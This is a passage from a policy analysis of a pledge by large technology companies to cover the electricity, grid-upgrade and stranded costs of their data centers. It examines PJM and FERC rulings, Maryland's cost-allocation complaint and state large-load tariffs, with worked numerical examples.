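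It is hard to know whether a plant was really going to close. An owner can seek a better price by announcing a retirement, and a technology company that needs additional supply has a reason to believe the announcement. The government may also keep the plant open without a technology company's contract. Power Magazine reported that the White House credits an April 2025 executive order with preserving 17,000 megawatts that would otherwise have retired. In Washington State, an emergency order from the Department of Energy requires TransAlta to keep a unit of its Centralia plant available. A technology company that signed a contract with a plant already under such an order might change who paid for the plant without adding any power.

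FERC has twice rejected TransAlta's proposals for recovering the cost of complying with the Centralia order, most recently in October 2026, according to Troutman Energy Report. A company that took over such costs would help ratepayers if they would otherwise have had to pay, but this would be a different kind of help from that in Commitment 1.

### Annual energy and dependable capacity

The pledge also does not specify how much generation a company needs. It refers to "generation resources and electricity" sufficient for a company's new demand but gives no unit of measurement. A company could match the energy its data center uses over a year, or the power the data center needs when the grid is under the most strain. These two approaches can lead to very different amounts of construction.

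Take a data center that can draw 1,000 megawatts and runs at 90 percent of that on average. A year has 8,760 hours, so it uses:

1,000 MW × 0.9 × 8,760 hours = 7.9 million megawatt-hours, or 7.9 terawatt-hours

A solar farm produces nothing at night and less than its maximum for much of the day. If its average output is 25 percent of its maximum, a figure known as its capacity factor, the company needs 3,600 megawatts of solar to match the data center's annual use:

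3,600 MW × 0.25 × 8,760 hours = 7.9 terawatt-hours

Measured by total energy, the company has now supplied all its own electricity. But suppose the region is shortest of power on winter mornings before sunrise, so the grid operator counts only 10 percent of a solar farm's maximum output as dependable. (The 10 percent is illustrative, and real values vary by region and year.) The 3,600 megawatts of solar then provide 360 megawatts of dependable capacity. The data center may need 1,000 megawatts on one of those mornings, and other plants would have to supply the remaining 640. To cover the full 1,000 with solar alone, the company would need 10,000 megawatts of panels, which would produce almost three times as much energy as the data center uses.

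No sensible company would stop at 3,600 megawatts of solar. It would add batteries, or contract with a gas plant or a reactor, whose output a grid operator can count on for much more of the year. But the text of Commitment 1 doesn't require this. A company that did stop there could claim to have met its "new energy demands" in full, while the shortfall in dependable capacity helped push up the auction price that everyone pays.

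CEBA credits Amazon with more than 40 gigawatts of carbon-free capacity, Google with more than 22 and Meta with nearly 28, and it argues that these companies have been bringing their own energy for over a decade. The argument has merit, because few other industries have paid for so much new generation. But these totals don't settle whether the companies are meeting the pledge, since the Google and Meta figures are global and include plants built for demand that existed long before it. CEBA's members have contracted for more than 127 gigawatts since 2014, of which about half is operating.

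Converting those gigawatts into household electricity use does not help much either. CEBA equates Amazon's total with the use of 12 million American homes and Google's with that of 4.7 million, which is 300,000 homes per gigawatt for Amazon and about 214,000 for Google. The companies may own different mixes of plants or have used different assumptions. In either case, a gigawatt in one company's total is not equivalent to a gigawatt in the other's.

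### PJM's attempt at a definition

In August 2026, PJM proposed the missing unit in a filing to FERC that cited the pledge by name. PJM (2026) set out rules for what it called "Bring Your Own New Capacity". PJM would count new capacity in megawatts of Unforced Capacity, which is a plant's maximum output reduced to the amount PJM expects to be available when it is most needed. The total would have to equal or exceed the data center's peak demand. Under this rule, the solar farms in the example would count for 360 megawatts, leaving the company 640 megawatts short.

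Under the plan, as PJM explained it in July, a data center could connect without new capacity, but in limited circumstances it would have to reduce its electricity use or switch to its own backup generators. PJM would call for those cuts before turning to the customers it pays to reduce demand in an emergency. It would count a company's new plant only after the plant had won a place in a capacity auction, which gives some assurance that the plant will run. Capacity from PJM's planned emergency auction would also count.

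PJM described its plan as consistent with the pledge. That is reasonable, since a promise to protect households from higher prices means little if it ignores peak demand. But the pledge never mentions capacity accreditation, and the seven companies did not agree to PJM's method when they signed.

On 9 October, FERC rejected PJM's plan to cut the electricity use of data centers that lacked matching capacity, along with the rules on what capacity would count. It found that the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). FERC accepted PJM's definition of a large load and its plan for a registry of them. PJM could therefore identify large data centers, but it still had no approved rule for deciding how much new supply each one had brought.

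### Where only the utility may sell power

State law can also limit how a company buys power. In many states a utility has an exclusive franchise, so no one else may sell electricity to customers in its territory. If a developer in such a state builds a gas plant next to a data center, selling the data center its output may be illegal. A technology company can usually still sign a financial contract with the owner of a distant plant, because the utility continues to supply the data center. It can also ask the utility to build a plant for it, but then it depends on the utility's terms and timetable.

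R Street's commentary calls these franchise laws the main barrier to the pledge. Hartman and Chandler argue that a special rate for data centers cannot fully protect other customers as long as the utility serves both. Suppose a utility with $10 billion of debt takes on a risky data center project, and lenders therefore raise its interest rate by a tenth of a percentage point. Once that rate applies to all its debt, the utility pays another $10 million a year, and it may recover some of this from households that have nothing to do with the project.

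Hartman and Chandler propose letting business customers choose their own suppliers. A data center would then sign a contract directly with a plant owner, and if the data center closed early, the plant's investors would bear the loss instead of the utility's other customers. They report that businesses are asking for this choice in ten states where utilities have monopolies: Wisconsin, Indiana, Iowa, Louisiana, West Virginia, Missouri, Michigan, South Carolina, Oklahoma and Virginia. They partly credit competition for Texas's readiness to serve new demand.

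State regulators prefer to use their existing powers. Ann Rendahl, president of the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners, said in response to the pledge that states and their commissions are responsible for setting rates and contract terms that keep data center costs away from other customers. In her view, a monopoly utility can serve a data center without passing on those costs if the commission writes good rules.

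Indiana is trying a version of this. The utility NIPSCO has a sister company, NiSource Generation Company, meant to provide power for large customers while protecting the others. FERC approved contracts between the two on 19 November 2026. Power Magazine reported that an agreement between NIPSCO and Amazon, which state regulators have also approved, is projected to save other customers about $1 billion over 15 years. Hartman and Chandler are skeptical of this approach, which they call a "monopoly within a monopoly", because the parent company still carries the risk. It will be years before anyone knows whether their skepticism is justified.

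Their argument is persuasive on the risk of stranded costs, which private investors are better placed to bear than households, but weaker on prices. Maryland and Pennsylvania already let customers choose their electricity suppliers, yet household rates there rose steeply after PJM's auction price jumped. If a data center in one of those states contracts with an existing plant, the utility's other customers don't bear the contract's losses, but they are still exposed to the resulting shortage. Customer choice would make it easier for companies to keep Commitment 1, but also easier for them to buy power that is not additional.

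The White House's July addendum to the pledge does not mention customer choice, although the governors who signed it have some influence over franchise laws. Seven of the ten states on R Street's list have governors who signed; the exceptions are Wisconsin, Michigan and Virginia. A governor would normally need the legislature to change a franchise law.

### Data centers beside power plants

Co-location is attractive because a data center next to an existing plant can avoid some of the wait for new power lines. But it can also let the data center rely on the grid for backup without paying its full share of the cost. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt data center gets 900 megawatts from the plant beside it. Under PJM's old rules for on-site generation, the company supplying the data center could subtract those 900 megawatts when PJM calculated the company's share of transmission costs, and so pay for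 only 100. If the plant then broke down, the data center might draw all 1,000 from the grid.

FERC ruled on this in December 2025, after opening an inquiry in February. Its *Order On Show Cause Proceeding* (2025) required PJM to write clear rules for co-located data centers and found that the old rules on subtracting on-site generation were no longer reasonable. Regulators had designed those rules for much smaller installations, such as rooftop solar, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*.

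The order created several ways for a co-located data center to use the grid, each with a different price and level of service. In the example, the data center could be served in any of these ways:

- Full network service would let it draw all 1,000 megawatts whenever it needed them, and it would pay accordingly.
- An interim version would provide interruptible service until the grid upgrades needed for full service were complete.
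- Firm contract demand would reserve a fixed amount, say 100 megawatts. If the plant next door failed, the data center would have to cut its use to 100.
- Non-firm contract demand would let it draw power only when the grid had room. There would be no charge for generation capacity, because PJM would not plan to have any available for it.

These options match the charges for co-location more closely to what the data center needs from the grid, which fits the pledge's promise to pay the full cost. They do not ensure that the power is additional to existing supply. FERC defined co-located load as a customer connected to the facilities of an "existing or planned" power plant, so a data center could follow the rules while taking its power from a reactor that has served the public for decades. FERC also declined to decide who has authority over connecting retail customers in these arrangements,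 which leaves the franchise laws in place.

PJM has spent much of 2026 revising its rules to comply. In April, FERC rejected PJM's proposed change to the definition of co-located load. FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026), issued on 18 June, accepted some of PJM's other proposals and sent the rest back for revision within 60 days. FERC agreed that the stricter limits on subtracting on-site generation should begin at 50 megawatts (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026, *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part*), but told PJM to measure that threshold by the demand a customer subtracts, not by the generator's size. Customers already using the old rules may keep them for three years from the December order.

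The June order also has penalties, which the pledge lacks. A customer that uses grid service it has not reserved will pay a financial penalty. One that twice fails to obey an instruction to cut its use will lose its service agreement. These rules may not apply until June 2029, the start date PJM proposed, but FERC asked PJM to justify that date and to consider introducing the interruptible services sooner.

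On the same day, FERC ordered PJM and five other grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large customers. It also left open a possible rule for parts of the country without such an operator, according to White & Case. The grid operators filed their proposals on 16 November. PJM wants to study new data centers and new power plants together in a single one-year review, Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. Some other operators proposed bring-your-own-capacity rules. If FERC approves those rules, a signatory could face a binding definition of new supply in some regions but not others.

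## Grid expansion: which upgrades a data center would pay for

Commitment 2 covers the delivery upgrades that a company's data centers require. A new data center can lead to three kinds of construction:

- its own connection to the grid, including any new substation;
- network upgrades, such as a rebuilt line or a larger transformer;
- regional transmission, meaning the long high-voltage lines that a grid operator plans years ahead for many users.

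A data center plainly requires its own connection, so on any reading of the pledge a signatory owes the full cost.

Utilities have not always charged data centers this way. In a fall 2025 report, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, examined PJM transmission projects and found that customers in seven states were paying for upgrades that data centers needed to connect. The cost was over $4 billion, according to the report's title. Energy Central, an industry website, explains that utilities spread the whole cost across all customers because the rules were not designed for single customers this large.

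Other customers will probably lose less than $4 billion, because data centers also pay transmission rates, which cover part of that amount. The total is for the whole industry, so it doesn't show how much the seven signatories owe. The report is evidence of the problem, but it came out before the pledge and can't show that a company broke it.

Deciding who requires a network upgrade is harder. Suppose a line has room for another 1,000 megawatts, and three data centers of 400 megawatts each connect to it over three years. The first two fit, but the third overloads the line. If "required" means that the upgrade would not have happened but for a particular data center, the third owes the whole cost and the first two owe nothing, although all three use the same amount of power. FERC found in 2012 that a PJM method with this flaw was unreasonable. The pledge has no rule for dividing the cost among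 the three.

Regional transmission upgrades are even harder to attribute to data centers, because they usually have several causes. Dominion Energy's latest long-term plan lists 88 transmission projects, costing $2.44 billion, that are driven mainly by data center connections, and another 37, costing $3.33 billion, that serve both data centers and other growth. Dominion did not determine whether data centers were the main cause of those 37, so a signatory could argue that its data centers don't require any of them.

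Commitment 2 is meant to protect households, so one reasonable test of an "adequate" payment is whether other customers pay more than they did before the data center arrived. The usual method of sharing transmission costs would often make them pay more.

### Sharing costs by peak demand

Utilities generally pool the cost of shared transmission and divide it according to demand in the busiest hour. PJM first divides the cost of regional projects among 21 zones, most of which match a utility's territory. For the largest lines, it assigns half the cost by each zone's share of the region's peak demand and the other half by a computer model of power flows, which estimates how much each zone uses the line. For smaller projects, it uses the model alone. Within a zone, the companies that supply customers pay according to those customers' share of the zone's peak.

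For example, suppose a data center makes a $1 billion network upgrade necessary, and the utility needs $120 million a year to recover the cost. The whole cost stays in one zone, where demand peaks at 20,000 megawatts. The data center draws 1,000 megawatts in that hour, or 5 percent of the total, so the annual cost divides as follows:

- data center: 5% × $120 million = $6 million
- everyone else: 95% × $120 million = $114 million

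The data center can pay even less by cutting its use in the peak hour. If it runs its backup generators then and takes only 400 megawatts from the grid, the zone's peak falls to 19,400 megawatts and the data center's share to 2.1 percent. It then pays about $2.5 million, and everyone else pays $117.5 million. The cut can save everyone money if the utility knows about it in advance and builds a smaller upgrade. But once the utility has built for the full 1,000 megawatts, the cut only moves the cost of the upgrade onto other customers.

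### Maryland's complaint

Because PJM divides regional costs among zones, customers in one state can pay for lines that serve data centers in another. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026), a state agency that represents utility customers, challenged this in a complaint to FERC on 7 May (docket EL26-63). The complaint concerns three rounds of PJM projects that cost more than $22 billion in total. The office attributes them overwhelmingly to data center growth, mostly in Virginia and a few other places outside Maryland.

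PJM assigned $2.0 billion of this cost to Maryland, about a third of it by peak demand and the rest by the power-flow model. The office estimates that Maryland customers will pay $1.6 billion over the first ten years, including $823 million from households. The average household would pay $345 over that period, or a little under $3 a month, and the average industrial customer would pay $15,074. The charges begin in 2029 and peak in 2033. Consultants to the office project that Maryland could be responsible for another $5.4 billion of projects built between 2031 and 2035.

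Three dollars a month is a small part of an electricity bill, but neither state can easily remove it. Maryland's regulators have no power to charge data centers in other states, as the Maryland congressional delegation pointed out in a letter to FERC. Virginia's regulators can charge data centers in Virginia, but only for costs that PJM assigned to the state. A signatory could therefore pay everything its Virginia utility asked for while households in Maryland still paid for part of the lines. Within a week of the signing, Rob Gramlich of the consultancy Grid Strategies had warned about divided authority, according to RTO Insider's *Questions Raised over Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026).

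The office wants FERC to make PJM study the three rounds again, determine how much of the cost is due to data centers, and move that amount to the zones where the data centers are or will be. Customers elsewhere would receive credits for what they had paid since a refund date set by FERC. In the longer term, the office wants data centers to fund the network upgrades they cause. It also asks PJM to remove data centers from the demand forecasts it uses to plan regional lines, because many proposed data centers may never open.

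The complaint quotes Commitment 2 and argues that the remedy it seeks is "necessary to deliver on this pledge." Eighty Maryland lawmakers also cited the pledge in a June letter to FERC. The pledge is weak as a legal argument because FERC must decide whether PJM's rates are just and reasonable under the Federal Power Act, and a voluntary promise by PJM's customers does not change that test. It is more useful as evidence that the largest data center companies accept the principle behind the complaint.

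In its 27 July answer, PJM (2026) asked FERC to dismiss the cost-sharing claims against it, because only the companies that own the transmission lines can propose changes to that part of its rules. The office had already added those companies to the complaint in May.

PJM also defended the method itself, arguing that regional projects respond to power plant closures and changing markets as well as to data centers, and that its planning process does not trace each line to a type of customer. It reruns the power-flow model every year, so a zone's share should rise as its data centers use more power. PJM warned that the office's remedy would bring back the older approach of charging whoever triggered an upgrade, under which earlier users of the line paid nothing.

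The yearly update works well if the data centers open as planned. If they don't, no power flows to them, and Maryland keeps paying for part of a line that was meant for them. Tom Rutigliano of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, called this risk "nearly impossible to forecast" in Inside Climate News' *FERC Order Bolsters Maryland Case Against Billions in Data Center Grid Costs*. The update also applies only to costs that PJM assigns with the model. PJM assigns half the cost of the largest lines by peak demand instead, and every zone pays a share of that half whether or not it uses the line.

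Another weakness of the model is that it follows only the flow of power, so it may miss customers who benefit from equipment that protects the grid when data centers suddenly disconnect. In 2021 a federal appeals court upheld FERC's finding that the model was a poor way to divide the cost of projects that keep the grid stable.

But the office overstates its case when it claims that Maryland customers get no meaningful benefit from the new lines. Lorig Charkoudian, a state delegate who signed the lawmakers' letter, told Inside Climate News that Maryland does benefit from new transmission but is paying "more than our fair share". If she is right, FERC would have to decide how much Maryland should pay, which is harder than deciding that it should pay nothing.

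FERC had not ruled when PJM filed its answer. PJM urged FERC to decide promptly because an unresolved dispute could make it harder to find sites for needed lines.

### Average cost or added cost

The office also wants data centers to fund upgrades directly, because moving costs to Virginia would not by itself make data centers pay them. A 1994 FERC pricing policy complicates that proposal. The policy lets a transmission owner charge a customer either the average cost of the whole system, including the upgrade, or the added cost of the upgrade alone, whichever is higher. The owner may not charge both, a practice regulators call "and" pricing.

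Suppose the existing grid in the earlier example costs $1 billion a year, and other customers paid all of it before the data center arrived. The table compares the $1 billion upgrade, which costs $120 million a year, with a $300 million upgrade, which costs $36 million a year. The table's amounts are in millions of dollars a year.

| How the utility charges | Large upgrade: data center pays | Large upgrade: others pay | Small upgrade: data center pays | Small upgrade: others pay |
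|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 56 | 1,064 | 51.8 | 984.2 |
| Added cost | 120 | 1,000 | 36 | 1,000 |
| Both | 170 | 950 | 86 | 950 |

If the data center pays average cost, the large upgrade costs other customers $64 million a year. The small one saves them $15.8 million, because the data center's contribution to the existing grid exceeds the cost of the upgrade. If the utility always charges the higher amount, other customers never pay more than the $1,000 million they paid before. This "higher of" rule is probably the best available definition of an "adequate" payment, although the pledge does not mention it. FERC Commissioner Judy Chang suggested in November 2025 that the rule could keep large new customers from raising transmission costs for others.

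The argument for allowing both charges is that a data center uses the existing grid as well as the upgrade. If it pays only the added cost, it contributes nothing to the thousands of miles of line that other customers have been paying for. The Maryland office makes a version of this argument. It wants data centers to pay average rates for using the existing grid and also to be responsible for the cost of expanding it, with the "higher of" rule as a limit.

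The case for keeping the ban is that charging both can make a new customer pay more than the cost it causes. In the example, other customers would pay $50 million a year less than before the data center arrived. The data center could also complain of discrimination, because a factory that connected years ago and uses as much power would pay only the average.

Exelon, which owns several utilities in PJM, has a different objection. It argues that if large customers have to pay for upgrades in order to connect, they will use the ban on "and" pricing to avoid the regular transmission charge. With the small upgrade, a data center that avoided the charge would pay $36 million instead of $51.8 million, and other customers would lose their savings.

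The Maryland Office of People's Counsel replies that FERC solved this problem for power plants in 2003. The owner of a new plant may have to pay for network upgrades in advance, and then gets the money back with interest through credits as it uses the grid. FERC treats the advance payment as financing for the upgrade, not as a second charge, and the courts have accepted this. A data center could likewise fund its upgrade and still pay the regular rate.

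This answers Exelon's objection but weakens the protection for households. If the data center gets its whole $1 billion back, all customers share the cost of the upgrade again, and those other than the data center pay $114 million a year toward it. Advance funding protects them if the data center closes early or never opens, but if it stays, the utility also has to charge the higher rate to protect them. It is unclear whether a signatory that paid for an upgrade and later received a full refund would have kept Commitment 2.

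FERC has accepted a stricter arrangement in the Southwest Power Pool, where some customers with uncertain plans pay the full annual cost of their assigned upgrades until they have settled which power plants will serve them. The remaining cost then goes into shared rates.

### FERC's large-load proceeding

A national rule could have settled some of these questions. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider a rule for connecting large customers, and his proposal included charging them 100 percent of the cost of their network upgrades. He asked for final action by 30 April 2026, according to ACEG's *FERC Docket Tracker*. On 16 April FERC said it would act by June.

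FERC issued the 18 June orders to PJM and the five other grid operators instead of a national rule. According to the National Law Review, FERC expected this approach to be faster and less likely to be delayed in court, and the Energy Department supported it. The decision also let FERC avoid ruling fully on how far its authority over large customers extends.

FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), the order to PJM, suggests defining a large load as a new business customer with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts at one site. The customer would also have to connect at more than 69 kilovolts and not share a site with a power plant.

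Two changes that the order suggests for PJM's rules bear directly on Commitment 2. First, PJM would have to disclose more about the cost of network upgrades for large customers. Steptoe's *Accelerating Grid Access for Large Loads* describes a searchable public database of requests, planned upgrades and estimated costs, which could make it easier to tell which upgrades a data center requires. Second, PJM would need a standard cost recovery agreement. According to White & Case, the large customer would promise a minimum contribution to the transmission owner's costs and provide financial security.

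Lawyers and consumer advocates disagree about how much this would achieve. Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026) describes the agreements as a way to make large customers bear the costs and risks of their network upgrades. Howland's *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026) reports that advocates from five states told FERC the order fails to address how PJM allocates those costs.

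The advocates have the better argument on costs that cross state lines. An agreement in Virginia helps Maryland households only if someone credits the data center's payments to them. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel has asked FERC to clarify which costs the agreements cover and to require prompt credits for the customers who paid. Consumer advocates in Ohio and Delaware and the Illinois attorney general's office joined the request, according to the Maryland office's *OPC asks federal regulators to expand and clarify 'show cause' order*.

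The length of the agreements also matters. When FERC accepted a similar contract for the Illinois utility ComEd in February, Chang pointed out that the customer's obligations lasted only 8 to 10 years. Transmission equipment can last 40 years or more, so other customers could still be paying for it long after the data center leaves.

The June order also applies only to future arrangements. David Lapp, who heads the Maryland office, told Inside Climate News that his complaint is the only proceeding in which customers can get relief from costs that PJM has already assigned.

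In August, FERC (2026) put the PJM case on hold for 90 days so that PJM and the transmission owners could prepare new rules. The owners said they planned to propose standard cost recovery agreements and penalties for customers that exceed their agreed grid use. Under the August order, PJM's November filing keeps the case on hold until FERC gives further directions. Patel (2026) reports in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* that five of the six grid operators had submitted changes by 19 November.

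FERC also left open the docket for a national rule, RM26-4, according to the law firm McGuireWoods.

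## Separate rates and paying for unused power

Commitment 3, on separate rates and unused power, addresses the risk of stranded costs. Even if a data center pays its full share of the grid's costs every month, it can leave other customers with costs still to be paid when it closes.

### How a cost becomes stranded

New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026), which compares how states handle the problem, cites a common way to measure these costs:

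stranded cost = cost not yet recovered − present value of what the asset can still earn

Suppose a utility builds a $1.5 billion power plant for a data center and spreads the cost evenly over 40 years, at $37.5 million a year. When the data center's 15-year contract ends, most of the cost remains:

$1.5 billion − (15 × $37.5 million) = $937.5 million

If the data center leaves and the plant can still earn $600 million from other buyers, the stranded cost is $337.5 million. If nobody needs the plant, the stranded cost is the full $937.5 million. The utility will normally ask its state commission to let it collect the money from its remaining customers, along with its usual return. A 9 percent return on the full $937.5 million would alone cost them about $84 million in the first year.

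Longer contracts reduce this gap but don't close it. RMI, an energy research group, notes that even the longest minimum contracts, at 20 years, end before most grid equipment wears out. In the example, a 20-year contract would leave $750 million unpaid. A commission could close the gap by having the data center pay for the whole plant over 15 years, at $100 million a year. Regulators already use faster repayment schedules for some coal plants that may close early, but a faster schedule protects households only if the data center makes the larger payments.

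Some of the gap may be tolerable, because if demand keeps growing, other customers may be glad to take over a working plant at 62.5 percent of its original cost. But many data centers could leave at once. Martin and Peskoe note that better chips or software might reduce the power AI needs, and a utility with several partly paid-off plants would then struggle to find buyers for any of them.

### The terms of a large-load tariff

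A large-load tariff has a size threshold that determines which customers must follow it. AEP Ohio, which delivers power in part of Ohio, sets its threshold at 25 megawatts. It also adds together sites under common ownership, so a company can't avoid the tariff by splitting a 40-megawatt campus into two sites. Thresholds have risen sharply since early 2025, according to *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* (Martucci, 2026). A high threshold suits the newest projects but can leave a 40-megawatt data center on ordinary business rates.

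The customer's promise lasts as long as the contract. Researchers at the Brattle Group, a consultancy, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compared 55 tariffs and similar frameworks. The median minimum contract was 12 years among those proposed since 2025, up from five years in earlier ones, the American Public Power Association reported. Many contracts also allow a ramp, a period of several years in which the data center owes less while it grows to its full size.

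During the contract, the minimum charge protects other customers if the data center uses less power than it reserved. A data center that reserves 1,000 megawatts under an 80 percent minimum pays for at least 800, even if it uses only 300. At an illustrative $10,000 per megawatt per month, it owes $8 million a month instead of $3 million. The charge usually covers equipment but not the fuel that the unused power would have required.

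Under Commitment 3, the company promises to pay the negotiated rates, which may not cover all 1,000 megawatts, even though the heading is "Paying Whether They Use the Power or Not". With an 80 percent minimum, the company could leave the last 200 megawatts unused, pay nothing for them and still keep its promise.

A minimum charge is worth little if the customer goes bankrupt, so most new tariffs require collateral. Dominion Energy's new Virginia tariff sets it at $1.5 million per megawatt, or $1.5 billion for a 1,000-megawatt data center. A customer with good credit can reduce that by up to 70 percent, to as little as $450 million. Dominion releases a fourteenth of the collateral each year.

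An exit fee applies to a solvent customer that wants to leave its contract early. Dominion charges all the minimum payments left in the contract, minus those for any capacity that another customer takes over. In Ohio, the fee is three years of minimum charges, according to the law firm Vorys. If those charges are $50 million a year and six years remain, a data center that can use the Ohio exit fee pays $150 million to leave, half the minimum charges it would have owed by staying.

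Finally, a commission can put data centers in a customer class of their own. If they share a class with factories, the factories pay part of any cost that the commission assigns to the class. Virginia's commission approved a separate class in November 2025 for customers of at least 25 megawatts that use power very steadily. The class's 14-year contract and collateral requirements apply only to customers who sign and begin service in January 2027 or later, so a data center that signed in 2026 avoids both.

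The pledge sets none of these terms, so a signatory could keep Commitment 3 under very different agreements. For example, Pennsylvania's regulators have proposed a model tariff with a minimum contract of five years. Kentucky Power proposed 20 years, along with a 90 percent minimum charge, in a filing that the Kentucky Public Service Commission reviewed.

The table compares four tariffs that commissions have approved.

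| Utility and state | Approved | Who it covers | Minimum contract | Minimum payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana Michigan Power, Indiana | February 2025 | 70 MW at one site, or 150 MW across several | 12 years, after a ramp of up to 5 | 90% of reserved capacity |
| AEP Ohio, Ohio | July 2025 | Data centers above 25 MW | 8 years, after a ramp of up to 4 | 85% of reserved capacity |
| Dominion Energy, Virginia | November 2025 | Steady users of at least 25 MW | 14 years, including a ramp of up to 4 | 85% for wires, 60% for generation |
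| We Energies, Wisconsin | April 2026 | 100 MW | 15 years | 100% of the cost of generation built for the customer |

Three of the four predate the pledge, as do most such tariffs. The fullest count comes from the *Database of Emerging Large-Load Tariffs*, which the Smart Electric Power Alliance (SEPA) keeps with the North Carolina Clean Energy Technology Center. In November 2025 it listed 66 tariffs and service rules in 34 states. *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs* (Lindemann and Haynes, 2026) reports that the total had reached 77 by 31 March 2026, from 60 utilities in 36 states. Regulators had approved 51 of these, and 26 were awaiting a decision.

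Regulators approved 29 of the tariffs in 2025, compared with 14 in the previous seven years. At least 43 of the 51 approved tariffs therefore predate the pledge, which followed a trend that states and utilities had already begun. Experts told Utility Dive that it was too soon to know whether the tariffs were working. The hardest test will come when the contracts end, which for most is more than a decade away.

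### AEP Ohio's data center tariff

Ohio has the best early evidence. AEP Ohio had stopped accepting new data centers because requests far exceeded what its grid could carry, and in May 2024 it asked the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) for a special tariff. Its original proposal would have made data centers pay for 90 percent of their maximum demand for ten years.

Two rival settlements followed in October 2024. Microsoft, Google and Amazon's data center business signed one, along with the Data Center Coalition and several energy companies. AEP Ohio signed the other with the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and Walmart. PUCO (2025) adopted AEP Ohio's version on 9 July 2025 and ordered the utility to resume connecting data centers.

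The tariff sets the minimum charge at 85 percent and phases it in during the ramp, starting at 50 percent in the first year. Customers must prove they control their site before AEP Ohio begins planning grid upgrades for them. Those without strong credit ratings and ample cash must post collateral equal to half of their minimum charges for the whole contract. A financial sponsor can post it for them but must co-sign the contract.

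These requirements greatly reduced the amount of power that data centers requested. In February 2026 AEP Ohio told the commission that its queue of data center requests had fallen from 30,000 megawatts to 5,642 megawatts of signed contracts. The utility called the original queue speculative. Much of it probably was, since developers often ask several utilities to serve the same project. Some of the other 24,358 megawatts may have been for real data centers that went to states with easier terms. In either case, AEP Ohio no longer has to plan its grid for customers who won't commit to paying for it.

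Some people in Ohio doubt that the tariff protects them. In *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025), the Ohio Manufacturers' Association complains that neither the utility nor the commission produced an analysis to justify the minimum charges. The association's expert testified that the tariff could "create several billion dollars in new costs to customers." Its energy group had signed the losing settlement, and the drop in the queue is at least some evidence in the tariff's favor. But the association has a point that a utility profits from building, so a tariff that makes construction less financially risky for AEP Ohio may also encourage more of it.

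The tariff also applies only in AEP Ohio's territory. Neighboring utilities protested during the case that they could still have to pay for part of any regional lines AEP built for data centers that never opened, much as Maryland may for lines meant for Virginia. Martin and Peskoe considered this a real weakness of the proposal, and a minimum charge in an Ohio tariff can't fix it.

The tariff also does not cover power plants, because Ohio customers can choose their own electricity supplier. PUCO has since addressed part of this gap in an order that cites the pledge. If a data center leaves its supplier and returns to AEP Ohio's default service, the utility would ordinarily buy its power together with everyone else's, and the extra demand could raise the price for all. The order requires data centers to give 180 days' notice before returning. AEP Ohio will then buy their power separately and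 charge them the entire cost.

The Ohio case suggests that the pledge's promise of "separate" rates has some value. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had opposed the utility's version of a tariff written only for data centers. In Indiana, they joined a settlement that had a higher minimum charge and a longer contract but applied to any large customer. The three companies promised in March 2026 to negotiate separate rates wherever they build, so it would be awkward for them to object to separate treatment in principle, though they can still dispute every number in the tariff.

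### We Energies' Very Large Customer tariff

We Energies proposed a tariff in Wisconsin in March 2025. The following January, Microsoft, one of the pledge's signatories, endorsed it as a model for making data centers pay their full costs. The state commission reviewed the tariff and did not agree that the original version did this.

One option in the proposal would have let a data center pay only 75 percent of the cost of a power plant We Energies built to serve it. Other customers would have paid the rest, which for a $1.5 billion plant is $375 million. The option was for capacity only, so those customers would presumably have received some value from the plant's electricity in return. Summer Strand, the commission's chair, objected that the option "opened the door to a lot of risk and uncertainty" for them, according to WisBusiness' *Regulators reject proposal to have ratepayers share data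 center power plant costs*.

The commission removed the option on 24 April 2026, seven weeks after the companies signed the pledge. The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *PSC Overhauls We Energies’ Data Center Tariff* (2026) lists the other changes. The commission lowered the size threshold from 500 megawatts to 100, lengthened the minimum contract to 15 years and required more reporting on how the tariff works. It also ordered We Energies to revise the tariff so that data centers would not shift transmission costs onto others.

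Clean Wisconsin, an environmental group that took part in the case, said the tariff "negotiated with tech companies" had not protected households and businesses enough until the commission changed it. The case is the clearest evidence against relying on negotiation alone. Under the original tariff, Microsoft could have paid everything it owed, and so kept Commitment 3, while other customers paid for a quarter of a power plant.

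The revised tariff's 15-year term can't by itself keep costs off other customers if the equipment takes 40 years to pay off, though the commission claims it "prevents cost-shifting to existing customers". Commissioner Marcus Hawkins worried about transmission lines in particular. If data centers use less power than expected, he said, the lines could become a "huge stranded asset", and the minimum payment would only partly protect other customers (Vernon Reporter, *Wisconsin regulators data centers must cover full cost of their energy needs*). We Energies raised no public objection to the decision.

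### Amazon, Meta and Google

Some signatories have publicized individual deals and estimated how much other customers will save. The best known is Amazon's agreement with NIPSCO in Indiana, which state regulators had approved before Amazon signed the pledge. Its projected saving for other customers is about $1 billion over 15 years, or about $67 million a year. According to Power Magazine, which drew on a post by Amazon's Matt Garman, Amazon's long-term agreements include minimum charges and financial guarantees.

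Meta's claim concerns Louisiana, where it announced a $10 billion data center in late 2024 and gets its power from the utility Entergy. At the signing, Dina Powell McCormick said Meta's operations there had reduced energy costs for the state's ratepayers by an estimated $650 million over 15 years, or about $43 million a year. Most of those years are still to come, so this is a forecast. It also covers only 15 years, after which most of the cost of a plant with a 40-year life would still be unpaid.

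Any such estimate compares forecast bills with and without the data center. Once the data center exists, nobody can observe what bills would have been without it. The estimates may be sound, but they come from companies with an interest in the answer, and a reader would need the contract terms to judge them.

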